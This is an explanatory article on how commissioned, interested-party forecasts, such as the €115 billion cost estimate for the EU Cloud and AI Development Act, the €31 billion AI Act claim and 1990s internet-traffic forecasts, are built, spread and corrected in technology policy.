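# Commissioned studies and interested-party forecasts in technology policy

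## What is a commissioned forecast, and who pays for it?

A commissioned study is research that a client pays for, usually to answer a question the client has set. In technology policy the client, or sponsor, tends to be a company or trade association with a stake in a pending bill, merger or court case. The study tends to contain a forecast, such as the jobs a network will create, the cost of a rule, or the growth of demand for a service. Consultancies, think tanks, survey firms and university economists do the work, but ministers and newspapers mostly see only a single total, the headline figure. Governments also commission forecasts, and they are then interested parties too, because they stand to gain or lose from the decision.

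A European dispute from 2026 is a good example. On 3 June the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which was still a proposal in mid-November, according to EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Under the Act, public bodies would assess the risks of each cloud service they buy and choose one of four tiers of protection for it. The upper tiers restrict who may own the provider and who controls its software. Only European companies could reach the fourth tier, and American ones would struggle to reach the third, according to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen in Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, objected the day the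 Act was proposed, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), and published a figure four months later.

### The €115 billion and its parts

Peters (2026), in *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag*, announced for CCIA that the Act could cost Europe €115 billion over ten years, "six times" the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. The €115 billion figure came from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank that CCIA had commissioned.

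The total has two main parts. Public budgets would bear €33.3 billion. Private firms in essential sectors such as banking, energy, health care and transport would bear €80 billion, but only if the Commission uses its power under Article 31 of the Act to extend the rules to them. ECIPE assumed that the Commission would do so for 25% of those firms' commercial workloads. CCIA puts the cloud spending of essential firms at roughly 15 times that of public procurement, so a quarter of it exceeds the public part. If cost rises in proportion to coverage, each percentage point adds €3.2 billion. The total would be about €65 billion at 10% coverage and €33.3 billion if the Commission did not use Article 31.

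These two parts add up to €113.3 billion, which is €1.7 billion short of the headline figure. Neither CCIA nor Rudra (2026), in *Big Tech Funded a €115 Billion Warning Against Europe's Digital Independence*, explains the gap. Rounding is the most likely cause, because €115 billion less €33.3 billion leaves €81.7 billion, which might well be rounded to Rudra's "around €80 billion". Postponed digital projects, which make up 2% of the total, could also account for the gap if ECIPE assigned them to neither part. Either way, the gap is 1.5% of the headline figure and matters far less than the 25%.

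The "six times" claim is a bigger problem. The €18 billion comes from the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the official estimate of what the Act would cost and save. That report puts the cost to public authorities alone at €4–18 billion, including €3–15 billion for moving critical applications to other providers. ECIPE's middle estimate of public cost is €33.3 billion, which is about 1.9 times the top of the Commission's range and 3 times its midpoint of €11 billion. A real disagreement therefore remains when the estimates are compared fairly.

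| 2027–2036 | ECIPE, middle scenario | Commission, chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to public authorities | €33.3bn | €4–18bn |
| Cost to essential private firms | about €80bn, if Article 31 extends the rules | €0.5–2.6bn, for risk assessments only |
| Cost to cloud providers | no separate figure reported | €0.2–0.5bn |
| Savings for public authorities | outside the total | €21–61bn |

CCIA is right that the Commission did not estimate what it would cost private firms to have to move their software, but wrong to suggest that the Commission overlooked the rewriting of software. The Commission budgets €20,000–50,000 to move a small application and €500,000 for a large one. One of its worked examples, a public database with more than 100 million visits a year, includes 8,000 hours of work, some of it spent rewriting code to remove proprietary components.

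Much of the remaining difference may come from one assumption, the share of demand that falls in the two strictest tiers. ECIPE's middle case puts 20% of affected workloads there. The Commission, in a separate calculation of market size, puts 10% of public-sector needs there. Both shares may prove too high. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the text as drafted is more likely to preserve the status quo than to shift public purchasing. If so, both the costs and the benefits will be small.

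### Counterfactuals, scenarios, multipliers and net effects

Every estimate of this kind depends on a counterfactual, the assumed course of events without the policy. The effect of the policy is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. If moving an application costs €200,000, the Commission's figure for a medium-sized one, and 30% of such applications would change provider within ten years anyway, then a rule that makes all of them move causes 70% of the cost, or €140,000 per application on average. Because cloud contracts expire and authorities put them out to tender again, the European Commission counts only the additional moves that the Act would hasten. ECIPE also adjusts for the national cloud rules that Germany, France, Spain and Italy already apply to some government bodies, since the Act adds less there. ECIPE puts Germany's cost at €396 per member of the workforce, against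 an EU average of €548.

The €115 billion is also only one of three results. ECIPE's narrow scenario gives €35.6 billion and its broad one €233 billion, six and a half times as much. A scenario is a set of assumptions about the future, and it becomes a prediction only when somebody argues that those assumptions are likely to hold. Rudra notes that ECIPE presents none of the three as a forecast, but CCIA's policy manager told the press that the private-sector costs were "not hypothetical but inevitable". The scenario doesn't support that claim, because its private-sector costs depend on a decision the Commission has not taken.

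Scenarios in this field do not always produce widely different results. ECIPE's *The Economic Impacts of the Proposed EUCS Exclusionary Requirements* (Bauer and Lamprecht, 2023) examined an earlier plan to keep foreign-controlled providers out of parts of the European cloud market through a security certification scheme called EUCS. It also used three scenarios, which differed in the sectors covered. Its country tables show an annual loss of real GDP between €537 billion and €572 billion, so the choice of sectors made little difference. Even the lower figure is nearly fifty times the €11.5 billion a year in the 2026 headline. The two studies cover different rules, and the 2023 study measures lost output across the whole economy while the 2026 study measures cloud customers' bills, but a minister who received both would have no simple way to reconcile them.

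A multiplier turns a direct effect into a larger total by adding the spending of suppliers and employees. In the simplest version, a share *c* of every euro is spent again within the country, then the same share of that, and so on. The total is 1 + *c* + *c*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *c*). With *c* at 0.2 the multiplier is 1.25; with *c* at 0.5 it is 2. The multiplier therefore depends on how much money stays in the country, and with data centres much of it leaves. The Commission expects each gigawatt of new capacity to need €3–4 billion of computing hardware, and most of the advanced chips in it come from abroad. The published breakdown of the €115 billion includes no multiplier. It consists of 69% for moving and rewriting software, 30% for higher cloud prices and 2% for postponed projects. CCIA calls the private-sector costs "spillovers", but they are the direct costs of applying the rules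 to more firms.

Last, a gross effect is what one place or group gains or loses, and a net effect is what remains after subtracting what moves elsewhere. The €115 billion is gross. About €35 billion of it is higher prices, and part of that would be a transfer from other Europeans to European cloud companies. The hours engineers spend rewriting code are a real cost, because the engineers could have built something else. ECIPE also puts no value on security or resilience, and says its paper is not a full cost-benefit analysis.

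The Commission's own figures need the same treatment. It estimates savings of €21–61 billion, which exceed the costs, but a significant part comes from joint purchasing. The Commission assumes that joint purchasing will grow from 2% to 20% of what national authorities spend on cloud and AI, at discounts that reach 20–40%. Governments could buy jointly without restricting who owns the provider, so these savings are little evidence of whether the restrictions are worth their cost. The Commission also wrote the proposal and had an interest in showing a positive balance. Its internal reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, cleared the assessment only at the third opinion (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026).

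### Four kinds of study

ECIPE's paper estimates what a rule would cost, the most common kind of commissioned study in legislative fights. The sponsor is usually whoever the rule would hurt. A Chinese example follows the same pattern as the American-backed one. The Chinese chamber of commerce to the EU hired the consultancy KPMG to estimate the cost of a planned tightening of EU cybersecurity law, and KPMG arrived at $432.83 billion. TNW's *Chinese chamber of commerce puts a $432bn price tag* reports that the method assumes European, Japanese and Korean products replace Chinese suppliers across 18 sectors between 2026 and 2030. Some of that equipment would wear out in those years anyway, so here too the estimate depends on what would have happened without the rule. The chamber calls the figure a minimum, but TNW advises reading it as the upper end of a self-interested position, which seems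 safer.

Studies of economic contribution estimate how much output and how many jobs an industry accounts for today, or will account for after an investment. Multipliers are used most in studies of this kind. The European Commission cites one by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, which estimates that Portugal's data centres contributed €311 million to GDP between 2022 and 2024 and will contribute €6.1–26.2 billion between 2025 and 2030, depending on how much companies invest. The estimate covers investment, jobs and suppliers but not effects on prices, so it cannot show what Portugal would otherwise have done with the same land, power and workers. The Commission warns that studies like this do not scale up to the whole of Europe "without large multipliers".

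A demand forecast estimates how much of something people will want, and it is often used as an input to other studies. The Commission took a market forecast of €320 billion for EU public cloud revenue in 2030, multiplied it by the public sector's 14% share and by the 10% of needs in the top two tiers, and estimated that only EU-controlled providers could win €4.48 billion of business. Lower and higher inputs gave a range of €2.5 billion to €6.24 billion. These are gross figures because they measure revenue, and any error in the market forecast changes the result by the same percentage.

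The remaining kind estimates the effect of a merger or of a remedy, which is a change that a competition authority or court imposes on a company. Officials and judges read it, but the public seldom sees it. When Google bought the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit, the consultancy Compass Lexecon advised Google during the European Commission's review. The firm says it helped to show that Fitbit's data "was not unique and of limited value to Google".

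### The market for studies

Four consultancies dominate competition economics in Brussels: Compass Lexecon, Charles River Associates, Oxera and RBB Economics. *Spamming the regulator*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, puts the combined turnover of the three other than Oxera at €34.6 million or more in 2021, up from €27.9 million in 2018. That sum includes merger and court work as well as published studies, but excludes think tanks and survey firms. The group also reports that Amazon and CCIA each paid Oxera for a report on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and that Google sponsored one by Compass Lexecon.

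When no statistics exist, survey firms collect the data. For *Beyond personal data*, Frontier Economics commissioned a survey of European companies that send data abroad. These companies, which would have to comply with any limits on such transfers, estimated the cost of compliance at around 4% of their global revenue. Academics work both as authors and as part-time consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory counted six members who did consultancy work among the 16 on the Commission's advisory group on competition economics. Political groups buy studies too. One in the European Parliament commissioned university economists to write *The impact of EU-China tariff escalation and retaliation*, a trade study with its own scenarios.

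The Commission is itself a large buyer of commissioned studies. For CADA, it hired Technopolis, Wavestone and four other organisations to measure Europe's computing capacity, estimate future demand and compare policy options. The resulting *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (European Commission, 2026) informed the proposal but was published on 11 August, more than two months after it. Some interested parties take a position without paying for a forecast. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecom operators, welcomed the Act in a position paper and asked for measures that create "real market opportunities for European providers".

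A client can shape a study without altering any calculations, because it normally chooses the question. ECIPE has worked for both CCIA and the Open Cloud Coalition. The Coalition asked what Europe would gain if customers could combine and switch cloud providers more easily, and *Breaking Barriers to Cloud Customer Choice* (Bauer, Dugo and Pandya, 2025) put the gain at more than €1.2 trillion in extra GDP. That result does not conflict with ECIPE's work for CCIA, since both favour open markets, and ECIPE may well hold that view whoever pays. A sponsor can choose a think tank for its known opinions and leave it entirely free. The breadth of the question also affects the size of the estimate. ITIF's *Pursuing Digital Sovereignty Could Cost Europe Estimated Trillions Over 10 Years* (2026) cites another think tank's estimate of €3.6 trillion for complete European independence in digital technology,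 which no bill has proposed.

The client can also influence a forecast through its scope. A study that covers only costs can be accurate and still leave out the reason for the rule. The client usually chooses when to release the study, too. CCIA released the €115 billion estimate on the day EU digital ministers met in Ireland, and ECIPE presented it to senior officials at a Dublin roundtable alongside the meeting. A website broke the total down by country so that each minister could find a national figure. Luxembourg's is the highest, at €1,711 per worker, partly because the workforce count leaves out cross-border commuters. The client also writes the press release, and in this one "six times" and "inevitable" are CCIA's words. CCIA did name itself as the sponsor in the fourth paragraph, which disclosure rules don't always ensure.

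Finally, a client can often decide whether anyone else sees the work. Corporate Europe Observatory complains that the public does not even learn the titles of the reports that consultancies submit in merger cases. When sponsors can withhold unwelcome results, readers see only a selection of the studies and cannot tell how many others there were.

Paying for a study can be legitimate, because a company often holds data that nobody else has, such as its costs, its customers' contracts and the time its engineers need to move a system. When the Commission tried to work out what a sovereign cloud service costs to build, the figures were in confidential business plans, and firms would talk only anonymously. One European provider spoke of an investment of €1.5 billion, another of €20–40 million to adapt what it already had. OMI, an organisation that wants governments to treat cloud infrastructure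 as a public utility, reported from a Commission workshop in June 2025 that "nobody knows" how much cloud capacity Europe has, and asked for a law to make providers publish it. Until providers have to publish such data, a study that one of them pays for may be the only way its records enter the debate, though outsiders can seldom check them.

That defence is stronger for some inputs than for others. A cloud company knows what it costs to rebuild an application, but it has no private knowledge of how many workloads public bodies will place in the strictest tiers, or of whether the Commission will ever use Article 31. The increase from €33.3 billion to €115 billion depends on whether the Commission uses Article 31.

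## How does a paid-for number reach a law or a regulator's decision?

A commissioned figure reaches officials through a chain of documents. The client announces the study in a press release, often on the day of a vote or a ministers' meeting, as CCIA did with its €115 billion figure, and repeats the figure in its response to a public consultation. Reporters take it from the release, an executive or a politician uses it in a speech or an opinion article, and an official may cite it in an impact assessment or a ruling. Many of these writers rely on the previous document instead of the study, so if one of them omits a condition, later writers are unlikely to restore it.

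Few paid-for figures go through every step on the way to a law or a regulator's decision, and whoever paid for the research doesn't always benefit from the number. For example, a think tank critical of the EU's AI Act based a widely reported estimate of the law's cost on a study that the European Commission had paid for.

### The €31 billion claim

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, sorts AI systems by risk and places its main obligations on "high-risk" ones, such as systems that decide who gets into a school. To prepare the proposal, the Commission hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much time a firm would spend on each of five requirements (training data, record-keeping, information,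 human oversight, and robustness and accuracy) and converted that time into money.

They also summarized what each type of stakeholder expected regulation to cost, based on 408 position papers from an earlier consultation. Consultation responses can reach officials through summaries like this, from which officials learn what companies as a group expect, but not necessarily who made the calculation behind an answer.

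For a company that met none of the requirements already, the extra cost was 17% of its AI investment. Renda and colleagues then projected costs for the whole economy. They labelled one set of totals "no BAU considered", where BAU (business as usual) means what firms would do without the law. They separately estimated the cost of a regulation limited to high-risk systems, and included a section on the method's limits.

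In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation (CDI), part of the Washington think tank ITIF, published Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which used these numbers to put the cost of compliance for European businesses at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CDI named no client. The paper applied the 17% to "all AI spending", which removed both the limit to high-risk systems and the allowance for business as usual. It also credited the 17% to the Commission's own impact assessment, citing page numbers that do not exist there. That error made the claim more persuasive because a critic appeared to be repeating the government's estimate. According to Tech Monitor, a Commission official also misattributed the study, to the European Investment Bank.

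The press reported the total within a day. One story, which ITIF reposted, carried the headline *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021). By then the figure was in dollars and applied to the whole law. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) criticized the think tank behind the figure and advised readers to look up its board members' biographies. That is sensible advice, but it would not have revealed the multiplication error. The €10.9 billion figure also changed meaning. Mueller's press release gave it as the yearly cost of compliance by 2025, while Tech Monitor reported it as the investment Europe would lose over the whole period.

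### The correction, in numbers

CEPS replied on 24 September 2021, two months after the headlines, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). It inferred that CDI had multiplied 17% by an upper estimate of all AI investment, and a Commission official had told Tech Monitor much the same. The arithmetic fits this explanation, since dividing €31 billion by 17% gives €182 billion of AI investment over five years. But CEPS had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, which leaves about €18 billion, and 17% of that is €3.1 billion. CDI's €31 billion estimate was therefore about ten times too high on the assumptions of the study it relied on, even before subtracting costs that companies would incur anyway.

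| Share of AI investment under the main rules | Cost over five years at 17% |
|---|---|
| 100%, as in CDI's total | €31bn |
| 35%, Mueller's share of the economy in high-risk sectors | €10.9bn |
| 15%, top of the Commission's range | €4.7bn |
| 10%, CEPS's assumption | €3.1bn |
| 5%, bottom of the Commission's range | €1.6bn |

Even the smaller totals assume that no firm already does any of the required work. If firms would do half of it anyway (an illustrative share), the €3.1 billion falls to €1.6 billion.

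Mueller had defended the figure to Tech Monitor before CEPS published. Mueller argued that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary because sectors worth up to 35% of the European economy fell under the high-risk heading and regulators could lengthen the list later. Part of this is fair, since CEPS itself conceded that researchers could challenge the 10%. But the 35% is the share of whole sectors, and the draft covered only particular uses within them, such as systems that assess students or determine access to education. Even if 35% of AI investment did fall under the rules, the cost would be €10.9 billion, about a third of what CDI announced. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller acknowledged that "the debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", and the €31 billion makes sense only if all of them are.

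Mueller answered the business-as-usual objection by saying that if companies already did what the Act demanded, the law was unnecessary. That argument concerns the law's benefits and doesn't defend the cost estimate. A firm that already complies pays little under the Act and changes little because of it, so a high rate of existing compliance lowers both the costs and the benefits.

CDI's figure for small firms, "up to €400,000" for one high-risk product, has a similar history. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system (a documented set of procedures for keeping a product up to standard) would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS thinks CDI added the top of that range to one year's maintenance, which gives €401,400. Only a firm with no such system would pay the full amount, and a second product would cost less. Commission staff left this cost out of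 their own total because they assumed most makers of AI systems already had such a system, which happened to favour the proposal. Haataja and Bryson also criticised the Commission's figures, in a short paper mostly about its cost analysis for a single firm.

The number stayed in use after the correction. In March 2026, while Parliament and Council were negotiating changes to the AI Act, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) used *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* to ask them to postpone the Act's deadlines. Bonefeld-Dahl heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE and sits on the Commission's Industrial Forum. The €31 billion appears only in the headline, which an editor may have written. The article puts the Act's cost at €3.3 billion a year, or €16.5 billion over five years. Bonefeld-Dahl also warns that compliance could take up to 40% of a small firm's profits and cut AI investment by 20%, but gives no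 source for either figure. Both match CDI's 2021 claims, but CDI's release applied the 40% to a business with a €10 million turnover and, by implication, €1 million in profit, while the article applies it to "smaller firms" in general.

### Where the €1.2 trillion came from

In July 2025, ECIPE's study for the Open Cloud Coalition put the possible gain to EU GDP at €1.2 trillion. Four months later, the same figure appeared in the title of a Google Cloud press release, *Europe Must Accelerate Cloud Investment to Unlock €1.2 Trillion in AI-Driven Growth* (2025). A reader who saw both could think that two teams had independently reached the same estimate.

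Google's version goes back at least to *Google's Economic Impact in the EU 2023* (September 2023), which Google commissioned from the consultancy Public First. Public First started from an American database that breaks about 800 occupations into 51 types of work activity. It marked the activities that generative AI could automate, following a method from the bank Goldman Sachs, and weighted them by wages. It then matched the American occupations to European ones and converted the time saved into output, assuming that investment keeps pace. The result was €1.2 trillion, or 8% of GDP.

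Public First listed the unknowns, including how fast AI would improve and how long firms would take to adopt it. It also stated that Google did not endorse any estimate in the report. Matt Brittin, then president of Google in Europe, nevertheless cited the €1.2 trillion figure in the report's foreword and again on publication day in *Now is the AI opportunity for Europe* (2023), both times without the list of unknowns.

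Google then commissioned a second consultancy. Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of generative AI in the EU* (2024) estimates a gain of €1.2–1.4 trillion, or 8% of GDP, after ten years if adoption is widespread. A summary of the study, *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU*, includes two worse cases: 5% if displaced workers fail to move into new jobs, and 2% if adoption comes five years late. Brittin (2024), in *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive*, repeated the range and the ten-year period. The next day Jackson (2024), in *Generative AI Could Add Up to €1.4 Trillion to the EU’s GDP*, reported the gain as "8% of growth a year". The study's 8% is the total after ten years, or about 0.8% a year, whereas an extra 8% every year would make the economy 116% larger over that period.

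A year later, Implement Consulting Group's *The European AI innovation opportunity* (2025) gave a single figure, an 8%, €1.2 trillion boost, instead of a range. That figure went into Implement's *Clearing the cloud* (2025), the report behind the November press release. A later chart in that report still shows the range, and the note under it gives the ten-year period. The note adds that there is "much uncertainty" and that part of the boost may already be in ordinary GDP forecasts, which allow for new technology. Google Cloud's release omits all of this and presents €1.2 trillion as growth that Europe would unlock by expanding its cloud and data centres faster, although Implement had estimated the potential of generative AI alone, under widespread adoption.

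ECIPE built a different model. Bauer and colleagues assumed that every sector in every member state reaches the cloud and AI adoption rate of the EU's current leader within six years. For AI they took a productivity gain of 1.7% a year, from within McKinsey's global range of 0.5–3.4%, which compounds to 10.6% over six years. For cloud they added a one-off 2.24%. The gain in each sector is then

output × digital-intensity weight × productivity gain × increase in adoption,

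with weights from 0.2 to 0.8. The EU total comes to 7.3% of GDP. If countries close only half the gap, it is 4%, or roughly €660 billion.

The country results suggest a problem in the formula's last term. Even with the highest weight, 0.8, both productivity gains, and adoption rising from no firms to all of them, the formula cannot yield more than 10.3%. Thirteen countries exceed that, including France at 12.1% and Romania at 32.4%. Most likely, the model uses the relative increase in adoption. A sector where adoption rose from 4% to 24% of firms would then count as a 500% increase instead of 20 percentage points, and the countries with the fewest users would show very large gains. Bauer and colleagues concede that some results "may appear unrealistically high", but attribute this to low starting points and keep the total.

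| | Client | Gain in EU GDP | Period | Less favourable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 2023 | Google | €1.2tn (8%) | not given with the figure | none |
| Implement Consulting Group, 2024 | Google | €1.2–1.4tn (8%) | ten years | 5% or 2% |
| Bauer and colleagues, 2025 | Open Cloud Coalition | €1.2tn (7.3%) | six years | 4% |
| Google Cloud release, 2025 | Google | €1.2tn | none | none |

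The two figures are separate calculations, but they don't confirm each other. ECIPE counted cloud, AI and automation, while Implement counted only generative AI. Averaged over the period each study covers, ECIPE's gain is about 1.2% a year and Implement's is 0.8%. The totals match because each is 7–8% of an economy of about €16 trillion. Google's own series adds little confirmation because both consultancies Google hired drew on the same Goldman Sachs work.

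The clients are also connected. Google Cloud was a founding member of the Open Cloud Coalition, as Computer Weekly reported at its launch in October 2024. Microsoft, a Google rival, called the coalition an "astroturf group organized by Google", meaning a lobby posing as a grassroots movement, in *Google’s shadow campaigns* (2024). The coalition's adviser Nicky Stewart rejected this, according to Capacity Media's *Cloud group defends autonomy after Microsoft claims it's bankrolled by Google*. Google Cloud's founding membership is not in dispute, so the coalition can't be treated as a client unconnected to Google.

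ECIPE dropped its report's caveats in the conclusion and in its publicity. An annex says that the gains "are not forecasts", and the main text says that customer choice "does not itself drive adoption". The conclusion says that the report "demonstrates" that more choice could unlock up to €1.2 trillion. The press release gave "over €1.2 trillion", with no scenario and no period. By October, ECIPE's *Seminar Invitation* (2025) promised the gain if Europe removed the barriers to cloud customer choice, attributing the whole amount to the reforms the coalition wanted. The advertised speakers were a director from the Commission department that handles digital policy, an adviser from the Danish presidency of the Council, and Stewart. None of the €1.2 trillion estimates compares Europe with and without a particular policy, so the same number can be used to support many different policies. According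 to Digital Watch's *Europe urged to seize AI opportunity through action*, Google's Kent Walker has also used it to argue for simpler EU rules.

### Why people with power use these figures

"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, argues that a lobbyist's figure works by helping legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, rather than by changing minds. Lobbyists spend much of their time with such allies, which makes little sense if their aim is persuasion. In this account, the lobbyist supplies research, drafting and political intelligence to an ally who is short of time, which makes the ally's own goal easier to pursue.

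Suppose a member of parliament has ten hours for two bills, and an hour of work moves either bill forward by one unit, so *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 10. If a lobbyist matches each hour spent on the first bill with an hour of staff work, the constraint becomes *p*₁/2 + *p*₂ = 10. The most the member can achieve on that bill doubles from 10 to 20, with no change in the member's opinions. A ready-made cost figure helps in the same way, because it saves an assistant from having to produce one. The theory fits the Commission less well, because the Commission can hire its own economists.

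The historian Theodore Porter explains why the help so often takes the form of a number. He argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to quantification when outsiders distrust them and they lack the standing to rely on their own judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed its cost-benefit rules under pressure from rival agencies and from the railways and utilities that its dams would hurt, while elite state engineers in France had more room for discretion. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," Porter writes. On this view, an official facing a hostile audience needs a figure that looks impersonal. A think tank's total can meet that need even when the important choice is hidden in an assumption, such as the share of AI that is high-risk.

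"The Business of Expectations" (2010), by Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, studies industry analysts such as Gartner and calls them "promissory organisations" because they sell expectations about technology. Their market forecasts influence what suppliers build and what customers buy, so a forecast can help to bring about the market it describes. Goldman Sachs and McKinsey are a different sort of firm, but their 2023 estimates of AI's potential played a similar role in the €1.2 trillion figures. Each consultancy that produced those figures could present its result as the local application of an established expectation, without having to defend that expectation from scratch.

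### Did the figures change anything?

There is little direct evidence, and most research on AI documents attempts at influence more firmly than their results. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy, and nine named information management, the channel closest to commissioned figures. These answers are informed perceptions. A 2026 study of AI firms' influence on regulation used news articles to identify 27 patterns. News coverage picks up open campaigns well but will tend to miss a spreadsheet sent to an official, and how often a pattern appears in the press does not measure its effect.

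Research on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms handle content and advertising, has the same limit. "Platform lobbying" (2024), by Robert Gorwa, Grzegorz Lechowski and Daniel Schneiß, examines the strategies of platform companies, and strategies are easier to observe than success. For example, some members of the European Parliament wanted to ban targeted advertising altogether, and the platforms opposed them. The final text bans it only where it uses profiles of minors or sensitive data such as religion or health. Either side could see that as a defeat or a partial win, depending on what it thinks would have happened without the lobbying.

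A citation in an official document does not prove that the figure influenced the decision. An official may cite a figure to support a choice already made, to show that the department has read the submissions, or to reject it. The Commission, for example, cited Copenhagen Economics on Portuguese data centres while warning against scaling such results up. A draft that changed after the figure arrived, with a record of why, would be better evidence.

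In December 2021, *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) shifted CDI's case from the €31 billion cost estimate towards the draft AI Act's definition of AI, arguing that it was so broad that the Act would regulate ordinary software. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has a narrower definition, but national governments had also pressed for one, so the change cannot be credited to CDI. The Act kept the quality management systems and the other main duties for high-risk AI that CDI had estimated would cost €31 billion.

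## How accurate were the demand forecasts used in telecom policy?

Telecom is a good field for checking forecasts made by interested parties, because many of the target years have passed and the outcomes have usually been measured. Forecasters have estimated how much traffic networks would carry, how much radio spectrum (the frequencies that mobile networks use) they would need, and how much money each new generation would earn. Most of the traffic forecasts were more accurate than their reputation suggests, though one in the 1990s was badly wrong. The errors that favoured industry mostly came from converting traffic or subscriber numbers into amounts of spectrum or money.

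### Doubling every 100 days

One badly wrong estimate of internet growth came from a company that sold network capacity. In *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a US Commerce Department report of April 1998, Margherio, Henry and colleagues stated as fact that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". Six pages later they attributed the estimate to UUNET, a large operator of long-distance internet links and part of the phone company WorldCom. The Associated Press then reported the doubling as something "the government said".

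Neither of the department's references leads to a measurement. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, a trade association later traced the claim to a February 1997 WorldCom press release and to a white paper by the software firm Inktomi that used data up to 1996. *Words Matter* (2003), a post on the security blog TaoSecurity, reports that the other reference was a telephone interview with someone at the market researcher J.D. Power.

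Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold a year. US backbone traffic had once grown nearly that fast. Odlyzko's *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* estimated that it rose from 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, or almost tenfold a year. But it reached only 2,500–4,000 terabytes a month by December 1997 and 20,000–35,000 by December 2000. Doubling every 100 days from the 1996 level would have brought it to about 37 million terabytes a month by December 2000, more than 1,000 times the actual traffic.

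Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, written at AT&T's research labs, showed that public data were enough to reject the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every three months. That rate means sixteenfold growth a year, which since 1994 would have given each of 500 million users 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Traffic on one well-documented link, between the Swiss academic network and the United States, grew by a steady 88% a year, even after its owners tripled its capacity. Odlyzko conceded that much of the evidence was circumstantial, since most providers kept their traffic figures private. He also used "doubling" loosely for annual growth of anything between 70% and 150%, but even 150% is far below the claimed rate.

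The claim that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year survived partly because it was useful to people who knew better. In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers on a mailing list what they had believed at the time. According to his summary of the replies, engineers at large providers had been sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but said nothing in public. The provider Genuity kept quiet because customers might have concluded that it was losing market share. AT&T's internet unit repeated the claim to customers. When Odlyzko showed its managers that the true rate was about twofold, many seemed disappointed. AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold, so the correction meant that it was gaining share, but the belief that it was falling behind had helped the unit win resources inside the company.

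UUNET's own claim also changed. Odlyzko's *off-topic* (2010), posted to the same mailing list, reports that UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, spoke in May 2000 of the company's *capacity* doubling every four months, and wrote at the end of that year that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold. By then people commonly repeated the claim as one about traffic. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, had written that data traffic doubled every 90 days in 1999. The Commerce Department had used the internet's growth to argue for a light, "market-driven" legal framework. Odlyzko put the cost of unnecessary networks at $150 billion in America and $50 billion elsewhere, though cheap credit and rivalry between carriers also contributed to the overbuilding.

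### A trillion dollars from 3G

While American carriers laid fibre, European ones bought licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks. The British government raised £22.5 billion from five licences in April 2000, according to the National Audit Office's *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001). Within a year, licence charges across the EU had passed €130 billion.

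The best-known revenue forecast came from the UMTS Forum, an association of manufacturers, operators and regulators named after Europe's version of 3G. *The UMTS Third Generation Market* (Eylert, 2001), a presentation by the Forum's chairman, forecast that operators worldwide would earn $322 billion from 3G in 2010 and $1 trillion over the decade. The consultancy Telecompetition, which did the modelling, started from existing forecasts of mobile subscribers and assumed that a share of them would switch to 3G. It then applied an adoption rate to each service and set prices based on what people already paid for similar services.

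This forecast came too late to explain the bids in the British auction. In June 2000, two months after that auction, the UMTS Forum (2000) was still working on its market study, and described its main recent activity as supporting 3G's interests at the world conference that allocates radio spectrum. The forecast mattered more afterwards, when the bidders were in debt. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that runs the conference, repeated the Forum's regional forecasts in its magazine (ITU (2001)). In *The Introduction of Third Generation Mobile Communications in the European Union* (2001), the European Commission called the market "largely untested" but still affirmed its confidence in it.

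By late 2001 the industry was cutting jobs and the Forum had lowered its forecast for the next few years. It left its 2010 forecast almost unchanged at $320 billion, according to *The trillion dollar revenue opportunity of UMTS* (Sidenbladh, 2001). Sidenbladh was the Forum's vice chair and ran Ericsson's EU office. The revised forecast required faster growth between those years and 2010, and Sidenbladh's slides give no reason to expect it.

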